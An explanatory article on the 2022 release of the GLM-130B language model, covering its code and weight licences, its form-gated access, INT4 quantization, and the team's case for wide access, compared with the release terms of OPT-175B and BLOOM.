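# The release of GLM-130B: Aohan Zeng's team, its licence and its access model

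## What was released in 2022, and on what terms

GLM-130B is a large language model with 130 billion parameters that works in English and Chinese. A student-led team at Tsinghua University in Beijing trained it between May and July 2022, on computers that the start-up Zhipu AI paid for, and released it that August. Anyone could download the code and reuse it for almost any purpose. To get the model itself, people had to fill in a form, and its licence allowed only non-commercial research.

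The best-known model of comparable size was GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020 and kept on its own servers. Outsiders reached it through an API, an online service that takes in text and sends back the model's output for a fee. Tsinghua KEG, the Knowledge Engineering Group where the project began, wrote in the launch post that GPT-3 was "not available to most people in the world" and that it supported only English. Most other models above 100 billion parameters were no easier to reach, according to Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, the paper on the model: their owners kept them private or offered limited APIs. Someone who wanted to take apart a model of this size in the summer of 2022 had very few to choose from. (Meta's OPT-175B and BigScience's BLOOM, both from the same year, were the main alternatives.)

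### Weights, code and their licences

Training a language model produces a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how the model responds to text. Inference means running the finished model to get output. Anyone with the weights and powerful enough computers can run inference without the developer's help, examine what happens inside the model, and change it. An API customer sees only the inputs and outputs, and only while the developer keeps the service open.

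Developers who release a model's weights can still keep some control over them. Under gated access, they give the weights only to applicants they approve. A licence sets what recipients may do with the weights after downloading them.

Code and weights are separate works, so each needs its own licence. The code loads the weights and runs them. GLM-130B's code repository takes up about 6 megabytes, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, while the weights take up 260 gigabytes. The team released the code under Apache-2.0, a permissive licence that lets people use, change and sell the code as long as they keep the notices. That makes the code open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires that anyone may use a work for any purpose. The weights fall outside that definition because their licence rules out commercial use.

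The Ecosyste.ms record for GLM-130B lists only "apache-2.0" in its licence field, and a reader who checked nothing else would mistakenly think the whole model was open source.

### Who did what

Aohan Zeng and Xiao Liu are the paper's two lead authors, with equal contributions, and both did part of the work as interns at Zhipu AI. Appendix E, which lists each person's contributions, names them as the two student leaders. Zeng is listed under most of the technical tasks, including implementing the model, designing its architecture, keeping the training stable, running and monitoring the training with Liu, and validating the model's performance alone. Zeng also built the evaluation framework with Zhengxiao Du, ran several of the main English tests, and worked on INT4 quantization, which shrinks the model to fit on cheaper hardware.

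Liu, Yuxiao Dong and Jie Tang wrote the paper's main text, and Liu, Zeng and Du wrote the appendix. Tang, of Tsinghua's computer science department, led the project.

The same list includes Zhipu AI as the GPU sponsor. The team had started looking for computing power in December 2021 but, according to its launch post, found no organisation willing to sponsor such a big project and make it freely public. Zhipu AI made its offer on 26 April 2022, and training began on 6 May on 96 servers with eight GPUs each. The company also sent staff to help evaluate the model and build a demonstration website.

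Appendix E doesn't list who chose the licence or decided who should get the weights, so Zeng's part in either is unclear. Neither the paper nor the launch post attributes any opinion on openness to Zeng alone, so the views on release are best read as the team's. The closest to a personal statement is Appendix G, on the model's broader impact, where the team argues for wide access. Zeng is one of the three people who wrote it.

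### August to October 2022

According to Ecosyste.ms, the GitHub repository was created at 20:21 UTC on 3 August 2022, early morning on 4 August in Beijing. Tsinghua KEG's launch post, *GLM-130B* (2022), is dated 4 August. In it the team announced that the checkpoints (the saved weights) and inference code were publicly available through GitHub, and that the pre-training and fine-tuning code and the paper were "coming soon". In the Chinese version on AMiner, a research website, the team made the same promise and described the model as 开源开放, roughly "open-source and open".

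The later dates come from the news list in the GLM-130B repository's README. On 24 August the team published a quantized version, which stores each weight in as few as 4 bits instead of 16 and so needs as little as about a quarter of the memory. The team released the paper on 6 October, and the machine learning conference ICLR accepted it in January 2023.

By then the release consisted of the following:

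| Item | How to get it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Code for inference, evaluation and quantization | GitHub | Apache-2.0 |
| Training notes and logs | GitHub | Apache-2.0 |
| Weights, 260 GB in 60 parts | Google form | The GLM-130B License |
| Demo and API | Online, without the weights | API free for individual users |

The checkpoint is 260 gigabytes because the team trained in FP16, which uses two bytes for each of the model's 130 billion weights. It came in 60 parts, which users had to download, join into one archive and unpack.

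It is less clear whether the team ever released the pre-training code. Zeng and colleagues wrote in the paper that the repository held the "code for our pre-training", along with the complete training notes and logs. But OpenI's *GLM-130B*, a copy of the repository on a Chinese code-sharing platform, has folders for evaluation, generation, quantization and logs, and none for pre-training. The copy seems to match the repository as it stood after July 2023, when the team made its last recorded change. The team also describes the repository in the README as mainly about evaluation. The training code may be somewhere else, because GLM-130B builds on SwissArmyTransformer, a library that the same group keeps in its own repository.

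### The form

The README links to the checkpoint twice, at the top under "Download Model" and again in the installation instructions. In the copy that Ecosyste.ms keeps, both links lead to the same Google form, so the checkpoints described in the launch post as "publicly available" were available on request. The README gives no acceptance criteria or waiting time, so an applicant cannot know beforehand whether, for example, a company address would be a problem.

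The links were still in place in March 2025, but that is weak evidence that anyone was still answering, because the team had not updated the repository since July 2023.

What the team did publish is figures on demand. Tang, in *ChatGLM*, a set of lecture slides from 2023, counted requests to use the model from more than 1,000 institutions in 69 countries since August 2022. His list of names includes Google, Microsoft, Meta, Stanford and MIT, and on the Chinese side Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Peking University. Other members of the project gave slightly different numbers:

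- Dong, in *ChatGLM*, a different set of slides with the same short title, had more than 1,000 research institutions in 60 countries between August 2022 and March 2023.
- Zhang (2023), in *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM*, a talk by Zhipu AI's Peng Zhang, had about 1,000 organisations in 69 countries.
- Tsinghua KEG (2023), in slides for a conference talk, had about 1,000 organisations in 70 countries, for the same months as Dong.

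The number of countries varies only slightly, probably because of different cut-off dates or ways of counting. More importantly, all four figures count requests, and none of the speakers gave the number of approvals alongside them. The slides are therefore good evidence of interest, but they don't show how readily access was granted. It is also unclear how an institution came to be listed. A single doctoral student or engineer filling in the form may have been enough to put Stanford or Google on the list.

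Tang's list also includes the ride-hailing company Didi and China Construction Bank. The licence would not have allowed them to use the weights in their business, though companies like these can have research groups with purely scientific plans.

### The licence

*The GLM-130B License*, by the GLM-130B Model Team, sets out the terms for the weights in six short clauses and a closing note. ScanCode LicenseDB, a reference database of software licences, lists it as "Non-Commercial" in its entry *GLM-130B License*.

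Clause 1 defines the "Software" as the model parameters, so the licence does not cover the code. It defines the "Licensor" as the "GLM-130B Model Team", without mentioning Tsinghua or Zhipu AI. This is unlikely to bother a university lab, but a start-up that hoped to negotiate a commercial licence would first have to find out which legal body could sell it one. The only contact in the document is a Google Groups email address.

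Under **Clause 2**, the team allows people to use the weights "solely for your non-commercial research purposes", with a copyright licence that is worldwide and royalty-free but revocable, non-transferable and non-sublicensable.

The licence is "worldwide" and "royalty-free", so a researcher abroad gets the same rights as one in Beijing and pays nothing. Ordinary academic work at a university lab is clearly "non-commercial research", but the licence does not define the phrase, so a lab whose project has a corporate sponsor would have to guess whether it qualifies. The test is the purpose of the work, not the type of organisation. A start-up could arguably run experiments on GLM-130B in order to publish them, but trying out the model to decide whether to build a product on it looks commercial.

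"Revocable" means that the team can withdraw permission, and the licence lists no grounds for doing so and sets no notice period. Apache-2.0 is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its conditions. A doctoral student who builds three years of work on GLM-130B has no right to go on using it if the team withdraws permission. The team could hardly delete copies from other people's disks, but a university that kept using them would have no licence to do so.

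The licence is "non-transferable" and "non-sublicensable", so a lab cannot pass its permission on to a partner. The wording does not make clear whether the lab can pass on the files. The grant covers only "use", but the same clause requires users to include the notice in "all copies", which implies that copies will be made, and clause 3 forbids distribution only for certain purposes. A lab that wanted to publish a fine-tuned version could read these terms as either allowing or forbidding it. The cautious course would be to publish the method and let others apply for the original weights themselves.

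**Clause 3** forbids using, copying, modifying or distributing the weights, or making derivative works of them, for "any commercial, military, or illegal purposes". The start-up therefore cannot sell the model, build it into a product, or sell a smaller model derived from it. This conflicts with the team's suggestion in the paper that small companies could run GLM-130B on their own hardware instead of paying for an API. A company that did so for its business would breach the licence. The military ban also affects some university labs, since a lab with money from a defence ministry would have to work out whether its project has a military purpose.

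The second half of the clause is broader. It prohibits any use that "may undermine China's national security and national unity", as well as uses that damage the public interest or violate people's rights. Because of the word "may", no actual harm has to occur. This probably adds little to the laws that already apply to a university lab in China, but it can matter a good deal to a foreign researcher. A political scientist testing how a Chinese-built model answers questions about Taiwan or Tibet is doing non-commercial research, which clause 2 allows, but might still worry about clause 3. The text has no exception for research or criticism.

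**Clauses 4 and 5** exclude warranties and liability. The team provides the weights "as is", and users cannot claim damages from it if the model fails or its output causes a loss, except where the law forbids such exclusions. These terms are standard and also appear in Apache-2.0. The team does not guarantee that the weights are free of other people's rights, which matters more for a language model than for ordinary software because the team trained it partly on text from the web. Users bear that risk.

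Clause 6 puts the licence under the law of the People's Republic of China and sends disputes to the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing. Tsinghua is in Haidian, so this is the licensor's local court. The clause would matter little to a Beijing lab or start-up, but a researcher in Toronto or Berlin would be accepting a Chinese court's reading of phrases like "national unity". The researcher's university might want its legal office to review the clause before anyone fills in the form.

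The licence ends with a note that it "is subject to update to a more comprehensive version". The note does not specify whether a new version would bind people who already had the weights. This omission and the word "revocable" make any user's long-term position rather uncertain. No fuller version seems to have appeared, as the text in ScanCode LicenseDB still has the six clauses. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, instead loosened its terms on later models. When mrfakename asked about the weights of a GLM-4 release in *License*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the developers confirmed that the permissive MIT licence covered them.

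## The team's case for wide access

The licence is strict for a model that the team wanted everyone to have. In the launch post, Tsinghua KEG promised that "anyone, anywhere can download it and use it on a single server". It gave fairness as its reason, since most people had no access to GPT-3. Two months later, the team added safety as a second reason in the paper's Ethics Statement and Appendix G.

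Zeng's team defends wide access on safety grounds, in reply to people who would restrict it to prevent misuse. Zeng and colleagues accept that a large language model can write text for telemarketing fraud, political propaganda and personal harassment. But they argue that restricting access leaves the models with whoever can pay to train them, which in 2022 meant governments and large companies, and that nothing guarantees those organisations will do no harm. If one of them used a model to deceive the public, outsiders who had never worked with one might not realise that a model was involved. Researchers with open weights could study what the models produce and build defences, such as software that recognises machine-written text or fake news. The team concludes that "promoting LLM inclusivity", meaning letting more people work on the models, can protect people better than keeping the models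 closed.

An API shows only the output, which would not be enough for much of this research. With the weights, a researcher can record the model's internal state at each layer as it processes a question, look for the source of a false or prejudiced answer, change the weights there and check whether the answer improves. Zeng and colleagues were thinking of problems with fairness, bias, privacy and truthfulness.

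The team also makes the smaller argument that wide access can save energy, because a group that uses the finished model has less need to train its own. Training GLM-130B used 442 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted about 257 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

### Why 130 billion parameters

The team chose GLM-130B's size so that people with a single Nvidia DGX-A100 server could run it. A model runs fastest when all its weights fit in GPU memory, and the server came with eight A100 cards of 40 GB each, or 320 GB in total. GLM-130B's weights take up 260 GB, which leaves 60 GB for the calculations. A model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights at two bytes each, needs 350 GB, so OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B needed a server with 80 GB cards.

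The team copied GPT-3's width of 12,288 numbers per token (a word or piece of a word) but used fewer layers. A layer of that width holds about 12 × 12,288², or 1.8 billion, weights, so GPT-3's 96 layers hold about 174 billion and GLM-130B's 70 layers hold about 127 billion. The table that turns tokens into numbers brings GLM-130B's total close to 130 billion.

Access also influenced the choice of number format. Zeng and colleagues trained GLM-130B in FP16, partly because older cards such as Nvidia's V100 do not support BF16, the 16-bit format that BigScience used for BLOOM. BF16 covers a wider range of values, which makes training less likely to collapse, so the team had to find other ways to keep training stable.

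Few people had a server suitable for GLM-130B. Nvidia launched the DGX-A100 in 2020 at $199,000, and the team conceded in the launch post that the A100 was "still unaffordable for many academic users".

### Fewer bits per weight

The team used quantization to reduce the memory GLM-130B needs. INT8 uses one byte per weight, which brings the model down to 130 GB. INT4 uses half a byte per weight, but the model takes up about 70 GB rather than 65 GB because the team left some parts, including the token table, in 16 bits. The INT4 model fits on four RTX 3090 gaming cards, which have 96 GB in total, or eight older RTX 2080 Ti cards, which have 88 GB. At Nvidia's launch price of $1,499 each, four RTX 3090s cost about $6,000, not including the rest of the computer.

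The hardware below comes from the README by Zeng and colleagues, and the scores from *Quantization of GLM-130B*, a guide in the team's repository.

| Format | Memory for weights | Cheapest cards listed | MMLU | LAMBADA | WikiText-103 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 260 GB | 8 A100 (320 GB) | 44.75 | 80.21 | 10.76 |
| INT8 | 130 GB | 8 RTX 3090 (192 GB) | 44.71 | 80.21 | 10.76 |
| INT4 | about 70 GB | 4 RTX 3090 (96 GB) or 8 RTX 2080 Ti (88 GB) | 44.80 | 79.47 | 11.05 |

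MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage. Both are scored as the percentage of correct answers. At INT4 the model loses less than one point on LAMBADA and gains 0.05 on MMLU, which is surely noise. It still beats the scores that the team gives for uncompressed GPT-3, which are 43.9 on MMLU and 76.2 on LAMBADA. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The INT4 version's perplexity is 2 to 3% worse on all three of the team's test sets. The team's phrase "almost no performance loss" is fair, though the loss is a little more consistent than the MMLU and LAMBADA scores suggest.

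Speed was a bigger sacrifice. With the team's standard software, four RTX 3090s took 139 seconds to generate 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words, and almost 11 minutes to generate 2,048. A faster version, built on Nvidia's FasterTransformer library, generated 512 tokens in 32 seconds on the same cards and in 27 seconds on eight RTX 2080 Tis. But with that version, both sets of cards ran out of memory on a 1,024-token prompt, half the length the model can handle.

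Anyone with a cheap machine faced another obstacle. The team distributed the weights in FP16, and its software loaded all of them into RAM before shrinking them. A user therefore needed more than 260 GB of RAM, at least once, to produce a 70 GB model.

### How the quantization works

The method is simple rounding. For each row or column of a weight matrix, the software divides the largest absolute value by 7 to get a step size, then stores every weight as a whole number of steps between −7 and 7. If the largest weight is 0.7, the step is 0.1, and a weight of 0.24 becomes 2 steps, or 0.2. If the row also contains a weight of 7.0, the step grows to 1.0 and the 0.24 becomes zero. Rounding this coarse works only if the weights in a row are fairly close together.

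Zeng and colleagues attribute GLM-130B's tolerance of INT4 rounding to the distribution of its weights. They plotted the weights of GLM-130B and BLOOM-176B layer by layer and found narrower distributions in GLM-130B, most clearly in two kinds of layer. On LAMBADA, INT4 rounding cut BLOOM-176B's score from 64% to between 35% and 48%, depending on the variant, and some variants produced no usable result. The gap between FP16 and INT4 scores narrowed as GLM models grew, from 26 points at 110 million parameters to 1.3 at 10 billion and 0.7 at 130 billion.

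The team credits the training objective. GLM models learn to fill in blanks in a text using the words on both sides, whereas GPT-style models always predict the next word. Dong was firmer in the 2023 slides, saying that the narrow distributions came from the objective and not the architecture. But the evidence is only a correlation. GLM-130B and BLOOM-176B also differ in training data, number format and several design details, and the team did not train two models that differed only in the objective.

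The team quantized only the weights. Many other methods also shrink the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text, so that a GPU can do all its arithmetic in the smaller format. Most of GLM-130B's activations stay below 6, but some reach 50 or even 100, and the model performs much worse without these outliers. In OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, outliers affect only about 0.1% of the dimensions, so software can treat those separately, but in GLM-130B they affect up to 30%. The team therefore kept activations in FP16 and had the software convert the weights back to FP16 just before each calculation, which takes some extra time but still saves memory.

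### How long the advantage lasted

Zeng and colleagues called INT4 "a unique property of the GLM architecture" and wrote that OPT and BLOOM could only reach INT8. That stopped being true the same month, October 2022, when Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues published *GPTQ*. They reduced OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four GPU hours, with very little loss of accuracy. Their method rounds a layer's weights one column at a time, adjusting the remaining columns after each step to change the layer's output as little as possible. They ran OPT-175B on a single A100 with 80 GB, or on two cheaper A6000 cards. At 3 bits, 175 billion weights take about 66 GB, slightly less than GLM-130B at INT4.

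Frantar and colleagues believed they were the first to quantize models with "hundreds of billions of parameters" to such low precision. The GLM team had released its INT4 version in August, so the claim depends on whether 130 billion counts as "hundreds of billions".

In *The case for 4-bit precision* (December 2022), Dettmers and Zettlemoyer reported more than 35,000 experiments on the OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-2 model families. For a fixed amount of memory, 4-bit weights gave the best accuracy in almost every case, so a 60-billion-parameter model at 4 bits generally beats a 30-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. They recommended splitting the weights into blocks of 64 to 128, each with its own step size, so that an outlier reduces precision only within its own block.

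GLM-130B seems to have been unusually tolerant of crude rounding. But its lead over other large models lasted only a few months, until a better rounding method was applied to them. That method mostly helps the case for wide access, because it made all large open models cheaper to run. It also meant that by the end of 2022 a researcher with a few good graphics cards no longer needed GLM-130B in particular.

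### Whether access helps defenders more

Zeng and colleagues did not measure how much open weights help attackers or defenders, so the safety argument is plausible but unproven. It is most convincing for flaws that nobody wants, such as inventing facts or repeating prejudices. More people looking at the weights should find more of these flaws, and no opponent is trying to exploit the same access.

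Deliberate misuse is a harder problem for the team's case, because the low cost that helps a doctoral student also helps a fraudster. At the speeds the team reports, one machine with four RTX 3090s could generate about 2,600 texts of 512 tokens a day, and no provider could see the texts or close the account. The team does not address this. Right after listing harmful uses, it writes that it does "not anticipate any hazardous outputs", but gives no reason.

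Wide access also helps defenders less directly than the argument implies. Researchers can use GLM-130B to study what such models can do in general, but not to find out what a government or company is doing with its own model. A detector or repair developed on one model may not work on another, because models of similar size can differ considerably in their internal activations, as the difference in outliers shows (30% of dimensions against 0.1%).

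GLM-130B probably added little to what an attacker could already do in 2022, though the team did not make this argument for wide access. Fraudsters could already pay for GPT-3 or download smaller models. GLM-130B was also awkward to use, as Tang acknowledged in the 2023 conference slides. Like GPT-3, it gave unsatisfying answers unless the user worded the prompt carefully. The argument would not apply to a much more capable model.

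### What the bias and toxicity tests measured

In Appendix A the team reports four tests, all in English, and presents them as a first step towards understanding the model's harmful behaviour.

- **CrowS-Pairs** has 1,508 pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one against it, and records how often the model finds the stereotype more likely. GLM-130B scored 65.8, slightly better than GPT-3 (67.2) and OPT-175B (69.5), though it was the worst of the three on nationality.
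- **StereoSet** combines a similar test with a check on whether the model prefers sensible sentences to irrelevant ones. GLM-130B scored 73.5 out of 100, against about 60 for each of the others.
- **ETHOS** asks the model to identify racist and sexist comments. GLM-130B did better than the other two in all four settings.
- **RealToxicPrompts** gives the model the beginning of a text and lets it continue. The team took 10,000 such openings, generated 25 continuations of each, and had Google's Perspective API rate the first sentence for toxicity. GLM-130B was less toxic than GPT-3 throughout.

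The team suspects that training on two languages diluted the stereotypes of each, and admits that the model may have Chinese biases for which no test existed.

These tests reasonably measure what an ordinary user might run into, but they reveal very little about deliberate misuse. A good fraudulent email is polite and free of slurs, so a model that writes them well could get a perfect toxicity score. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model until the scores no longer apply. ETHOS is the exception, since a model that recognises hate speech could help moderators.

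All four comparisons include GPT-3, although OpenAI never released its weights, so measuring bias from outside evidently did not require open weights. The team's case for open weights therefore has to depend on finding the cause of the bias inside the model and removing it, which the team did not attempt in Appendix A.

### Who used the weights

Some outsiders ran the model on cheaper hardware, as the team had hoped. On 18 October 2022, moyix (2022) posted on Twitter about running the INT4 model on two A6000 cards, at around two minutes per sample, and could hardly believe that it worked. The output seemed "pretty weird" for a model of this size. Asked whether quantization had made it worse, moyix could not tell without enough GPUs to run the full version, and so could not check the team's main claim about the model.

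Stanford researchers included GLM-130B in HELM, a large comparison of language models. According to Dong's summary, it was close to GPT-3 on accuracy and toxicity, and the best of the 100-billion-parameter models on robustness and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). This independent scrutiny of a Chinese model was a benefit of the release, but the testers compared outputs and did not need to examine the model's internals.

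The research on model internals that most closely followed GLM-130B's release was about efficiency. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer drew on the GLM team's findings about outliers but ran their experiments on other models. The team also predicted defensive work, such as using GLM-130B's weights to build a detector of machine-written text. Clear cases of this are hard to find, which may be because BLOOM and the smaller OPT models served just as well.

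### Small companies and the licence

In Appendix G.2, Zeng and colleagues say small companies could use GLM-130B to avoid API fees and to train smaller models for their own tasks. A firm with years of customer-service records could fine-tune GLM-130B on them to teach it the firm's field. But the GLM-130B Model Team's licence bans commercial use, which rules all of this out.

The team doesn't mention the ban in the Ethics Statement or Appendix G. The closest it comes to justifying it is in Appendix A, where it explains that applicants must agree, before they get the weights, not to use the model for anything harmful to society. That is a reason to exclude fraudsters, but not an online shop with a chatbot. It also fits badly with the Ethics Statement, where the team plays down restriction as a defence.

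The most charitable reading is that the team meant "open" by the standards of 2022. Zeng and colleagues had applied several times for OPT-175B's weights and were still waiting months later, so they had to copy its scores from Meta's paper. Compared with the access offered to OPT-175B or GPT-3, a free download for researchers in any country was generous, even if they had to fill in a form first. The team also writes in Appendix G.2 of "more open LLMs in the future", so the passage on companies may describe where they thought the field was heading.

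Commercial interests may explain the rest. Zhipu AI paid for the training, and Tang's slides show that the team kept the 130-billion-parameter chat model it built on GLM-130B closed and offered it through an API. A company with such plans has an obvious reason to stop others from selling the same model, but the team never gave this as its motive.

The application form did not limit access to the weights for long. In April 2023 a Hugging Face user, ianZzzzzz (2023), posted a copy as *GLM-130B-quant-int4-4gpu*, already reduced to INT4 and split for four GPUs. People could use this copy without applying and without the 260 GB of memory.

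## How OPT-175B and BLOOM set their terms

Two other models of roughly GLM-130B's size came out in 2022 with downloadable weights. Meta checked who was requesting OPT-175B before sending them the weights. BigScience let anyone download BLOOM but restricted how they could use it. GLM-130B's terms are much closer to Meta's.

### OPT-175B

Meta announced OPT-175B on 3 May 2022, three days before GLM-130B's training began. In the model's paper, *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) argued that paid APIs left researchers without the weights and so held back work on bias and toxicity. The GLM team made much the same argument five months later.

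Meta's team still did not want companies to build on the model. Zhang and colleagues called the technology "premature for commercial deployment". OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3, made up facts and tended to repeat itself. The team had left out known remedies because it aimed to reproduce GPT-3. It gave the weights only to researchers, hoping they would measure these faults before anyone put the model into a product. Meta AI's launch announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), gives a shorter reason: "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

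Academics, people in government and civil society organisations, and industry research laboratories could apply. An unaffiliated programmer had no category to apply under.

Meta let people download the smaller versions of OPT-175B without applying. It put seven online at once, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and promised a 66-billion-parameter one soon after. They came under the same non-commercial licence, but the 30-billion version carried an MIT tag on Hugging Face until a user pointed out the mismatch in *Facebook/opt-30b license*.

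The GLM team probably based its licence on Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022). The two grants of rights share most of their wording, including the limit to non-commercial research. But Meta's version explicitly lets researchers distribute the model and make derivative works for such research, while GLM-130B's licence leaves unclear whether they may.

Meta's licence is stricter in other ways. It bans military use, work in the service of nuclear technology, biometric processing and surveillance, "including any research or development relating to surveillance". A political scientist studying how a police force might misuse a language model could breach the surveillance ban. Users must also cover Meta's legal costs if their use of the model leads to a claim against the company, a term that a university's lawyers might well refuse. The licence ends automatically if the user breaches it,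 and Meta can end it at any time by giving notice.

### BLOOM

BigScience was a year-long research workshop with about a thousand participants, and Hugging Face staff played a large part in it. The workshop released BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, in July 2022. Anyone could download the weights without waiting for approval.

BigScience wanted people to be able to examine its model "without distinction of location or affiliation" (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022, *Social Context of LLMs*). The participants first considered a non-commercial licence like Meta's, but dropped the idea for two reasons. They found commercial use hard to define, and whether a use was commercial often mattered less to the risk of harm than other features of the use. For example, a charity's free chatbot that gives bad medical advice can do more damage than a bookshop's paid search tool.

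BigScience wrote a Responsible AI License, or RAIL, for BLOOM, which allows broad use, including commercial use, but lists forbidden uses. The licence, dated 19 May 2022, gives users a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy, modify and distribute the model, and to offer it as an online service (BigScience, 2022). Unlike someone building on GLM-130B or OPT-175B, a doctoral student who builds on BLOOM does not have to worry that the developers will withdraw permission.

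The licence forbids 13 uses, among them:

- exploiting or harming minors
- spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others
- publishing machine-generated text without disclosing that a machine wrote it
- making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights
- giving medical advice or interpreting medical results
- producing information for use in law enforcement, immigration or asylum cases

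BLOOM's licence does not list military use among its banned uses, although the OPT-175B and GLM-130B licences both ban it. An army could apparently use BLOOM to summarise supply reports. The licence does prohibit some medical uses, so a hospital could not use the model to explain a blood test.

Anyone who passes BLOOM on must pass on its restrictions too. A company can fine-tune it into a customer-service chatbot, charge for it and write its own contract, but the contract has to include the 13 bans as enforceable terms. The same applies to a new model trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly. Some users found the arrangement confusing. Louis-P asked in *bigscience BLOOM is a non-commercial model??* whether a small organisation could use the model, and BigScience replied that the licence did not rule out commercial use in general but might prohibit particular applications.

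The bans can also restrict legitimate research. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a thread opened by yjernite, a researcher called murawaki objected to the rule on disclosing machine-generated text. He works on linguistic steganography, which means hiding secret messages in ordinary-looking text, for instance to get past censors. Labelling the text as machine-generated would defeat the purpose. BigScience promised to discuss the point.

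### The three releases compared

| | GLM-130B | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to the weights | Google form | Application, with manual screening | Direct download |
| Commercial use | No | No | Yes |
| Forbidden uses | Military or illegal use; harm to China's security or unity, the public interest or people's rights | Military, nuclear, surveillance, biometric or illegal use | 13 listed uses |
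| Governing law | China | California | None named |
| Code licence | Apache-2.0 | MIT for most of it | Apache-2.0 |
| Published training records | Notes and logs | Logbook | Chronicle of the training run |
| Minimum hardware stated in 2022 | 4 RTX 3090 or 8 RTX 2080 Ti (INT4) | 16 V100 (Meta); 8 RTX 3090 at INT8 (GLM team) | 8 RTX 3090 at INT8 (GLM team) |

All three teams published more about their training than was usual at the time. OPT-175B's run needed at least 35 manual restarts over two months because of hardware failures. Zhang and colleagues wanted other groups to learn from problems like these, which research papers generally leave out. BigScience had an easier time, with one or two GPU failures a week, according to its paper, *BLOOM* (2022).

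### Screening and delay

Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022), an update from 26 July, reports that the company had received more than 4,500 requests and granted access to 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry research laboratories. Staff screened each request by hand and gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, wrote from a university or research laboratory address, and described their plans in detail.

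These numbers do not give an approval rate, because several people at one university may have applied separately and Meta did not say how many of the other requests it had refused and how many were still pending.

Zeng and colleagues were among those who waited for months. They look like strong candidates by Meta's criteria, with publications, university addresses and an obvious research purpose. They mention the delay in a footnote to their paper but give no reason. Meta may have had a backlog, or it may have been reluctant to help a team with a competing model. The licence's ban on access from countries under US embargo would not explain the delay, since China was not one of them.

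Zeng and colleagues could download BLOOM and test it on the MMLU exam questions with the same prompts they used for GLM-130B. Because of the delay, they could not do this with OPT-175B, so they left it out of their main MMLU comparison.

Meta's priorities also did not fit well with its hope of bringing in "more voices", because a student with no publications, at a university with no reputation in the field, would have been among the last considered.

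Evidence that screening prevented misuse is much harder to find. If Meta turned away a fraudster in 2022, the refusal would have left no public trace. A similar scheme failed the following year. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023, and again gave the weights to approved researchers. The grant in Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* uses the same words as OPT-175B's. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and from then on anyone could get them without applying.

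A leak becomes more likely as a scheme like this admits more people, because each of them receives a complete copy. If each of the 668 recipients of OPT-175B had a one in a thousand chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^668, or about 49%. OPT-175B does not seem to have had a leak that drew as much attention as LLaMA's, perhaps because so few people had the hardware to run it.

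The best argument for screening is therefore that it lets researchers study a model for a while before everyone else has it. Meta described its approach as expanding access gradually, but with LLaMA the period of restricted access lasted about a week. Manual screening probably keeps out casual misusers, but in these two releases the burden on researchers is better documented than the benefit.

### Restrictions after the download

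BigScience relied on people obeying the licence once they had the weights, not on keeping the weights secret. The RAIL Initiative promotes such licences and helped to write BLOOM's. Its *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, which explains a later version for general use, leaves enforcement to each developer's discretion. The group describes the restrictions as a deterrent but concedes that their "mere presence" might not be enough.

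BLOOM's licence also reserves a right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise". A developer could do this with an online service, but has no obvious way to switch off a copy on someone else's server.

The largest study of what happens to licence terms in practice suggests that most developers do not pass them on. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub, the code-sharing site, for software that used any of 9,112 popular Hugging Face models, and compared each model's licence with the software's. The two conflicted in 35.5% of about 362,000 pairs, usually because the developer had put the software under a permissive licence without the model's restrictions. Only 0.4% of the software that used models under machine-learning licences, a category that includes RAILs, kept terms of that kind. The figure was 6.7% for non-commercial licences, the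 type that GLM-130B and OPT-175B have.

These figures probably overstate how often people break the rules. Much of this software may contain just a line of code that fetches the model from Hugging Face. Its author can reasonably put that code under MIT while the model keeps its own licence, and BLOOM's duty to pass on the terms applies to people who distribute the model or offer it as a service. The result also depends heavily on the definition of a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues found conflicts in only 3.2% of pairs when they used a European Union compatibility table, which was not designed for machine-learning licences. They also did not look at what people did with the software, so the figures don't show whether developers who dropped or kept the terms did anything on BLOOM's list of banned uses.

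The study shows that the terms often don't reach the next user. Someone who installs a program with an MIT licence has little reason to suspect that the model inside it must not be used for medical advice.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that licences also tended to lose restrictions when people adapted models and uploaded new versions. It concluded that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement.

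Supporters of use restrictions accept that nobody can monitor them properly. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, counted such restrictions on 12.1% of the roughly 650,000 Hugging Face models that had a licence, so the idea has spread well beyond BLOOM. But they call tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking". A scanner can detect that a program uses a certain model, but not whether someone is using the program to harass people. McDuff and colleagues suggest watermarking a model's output and fingerprinting the model itself. These methods would help identify the model behind a harmful text, though someone would still have to find the text and the person responsible.

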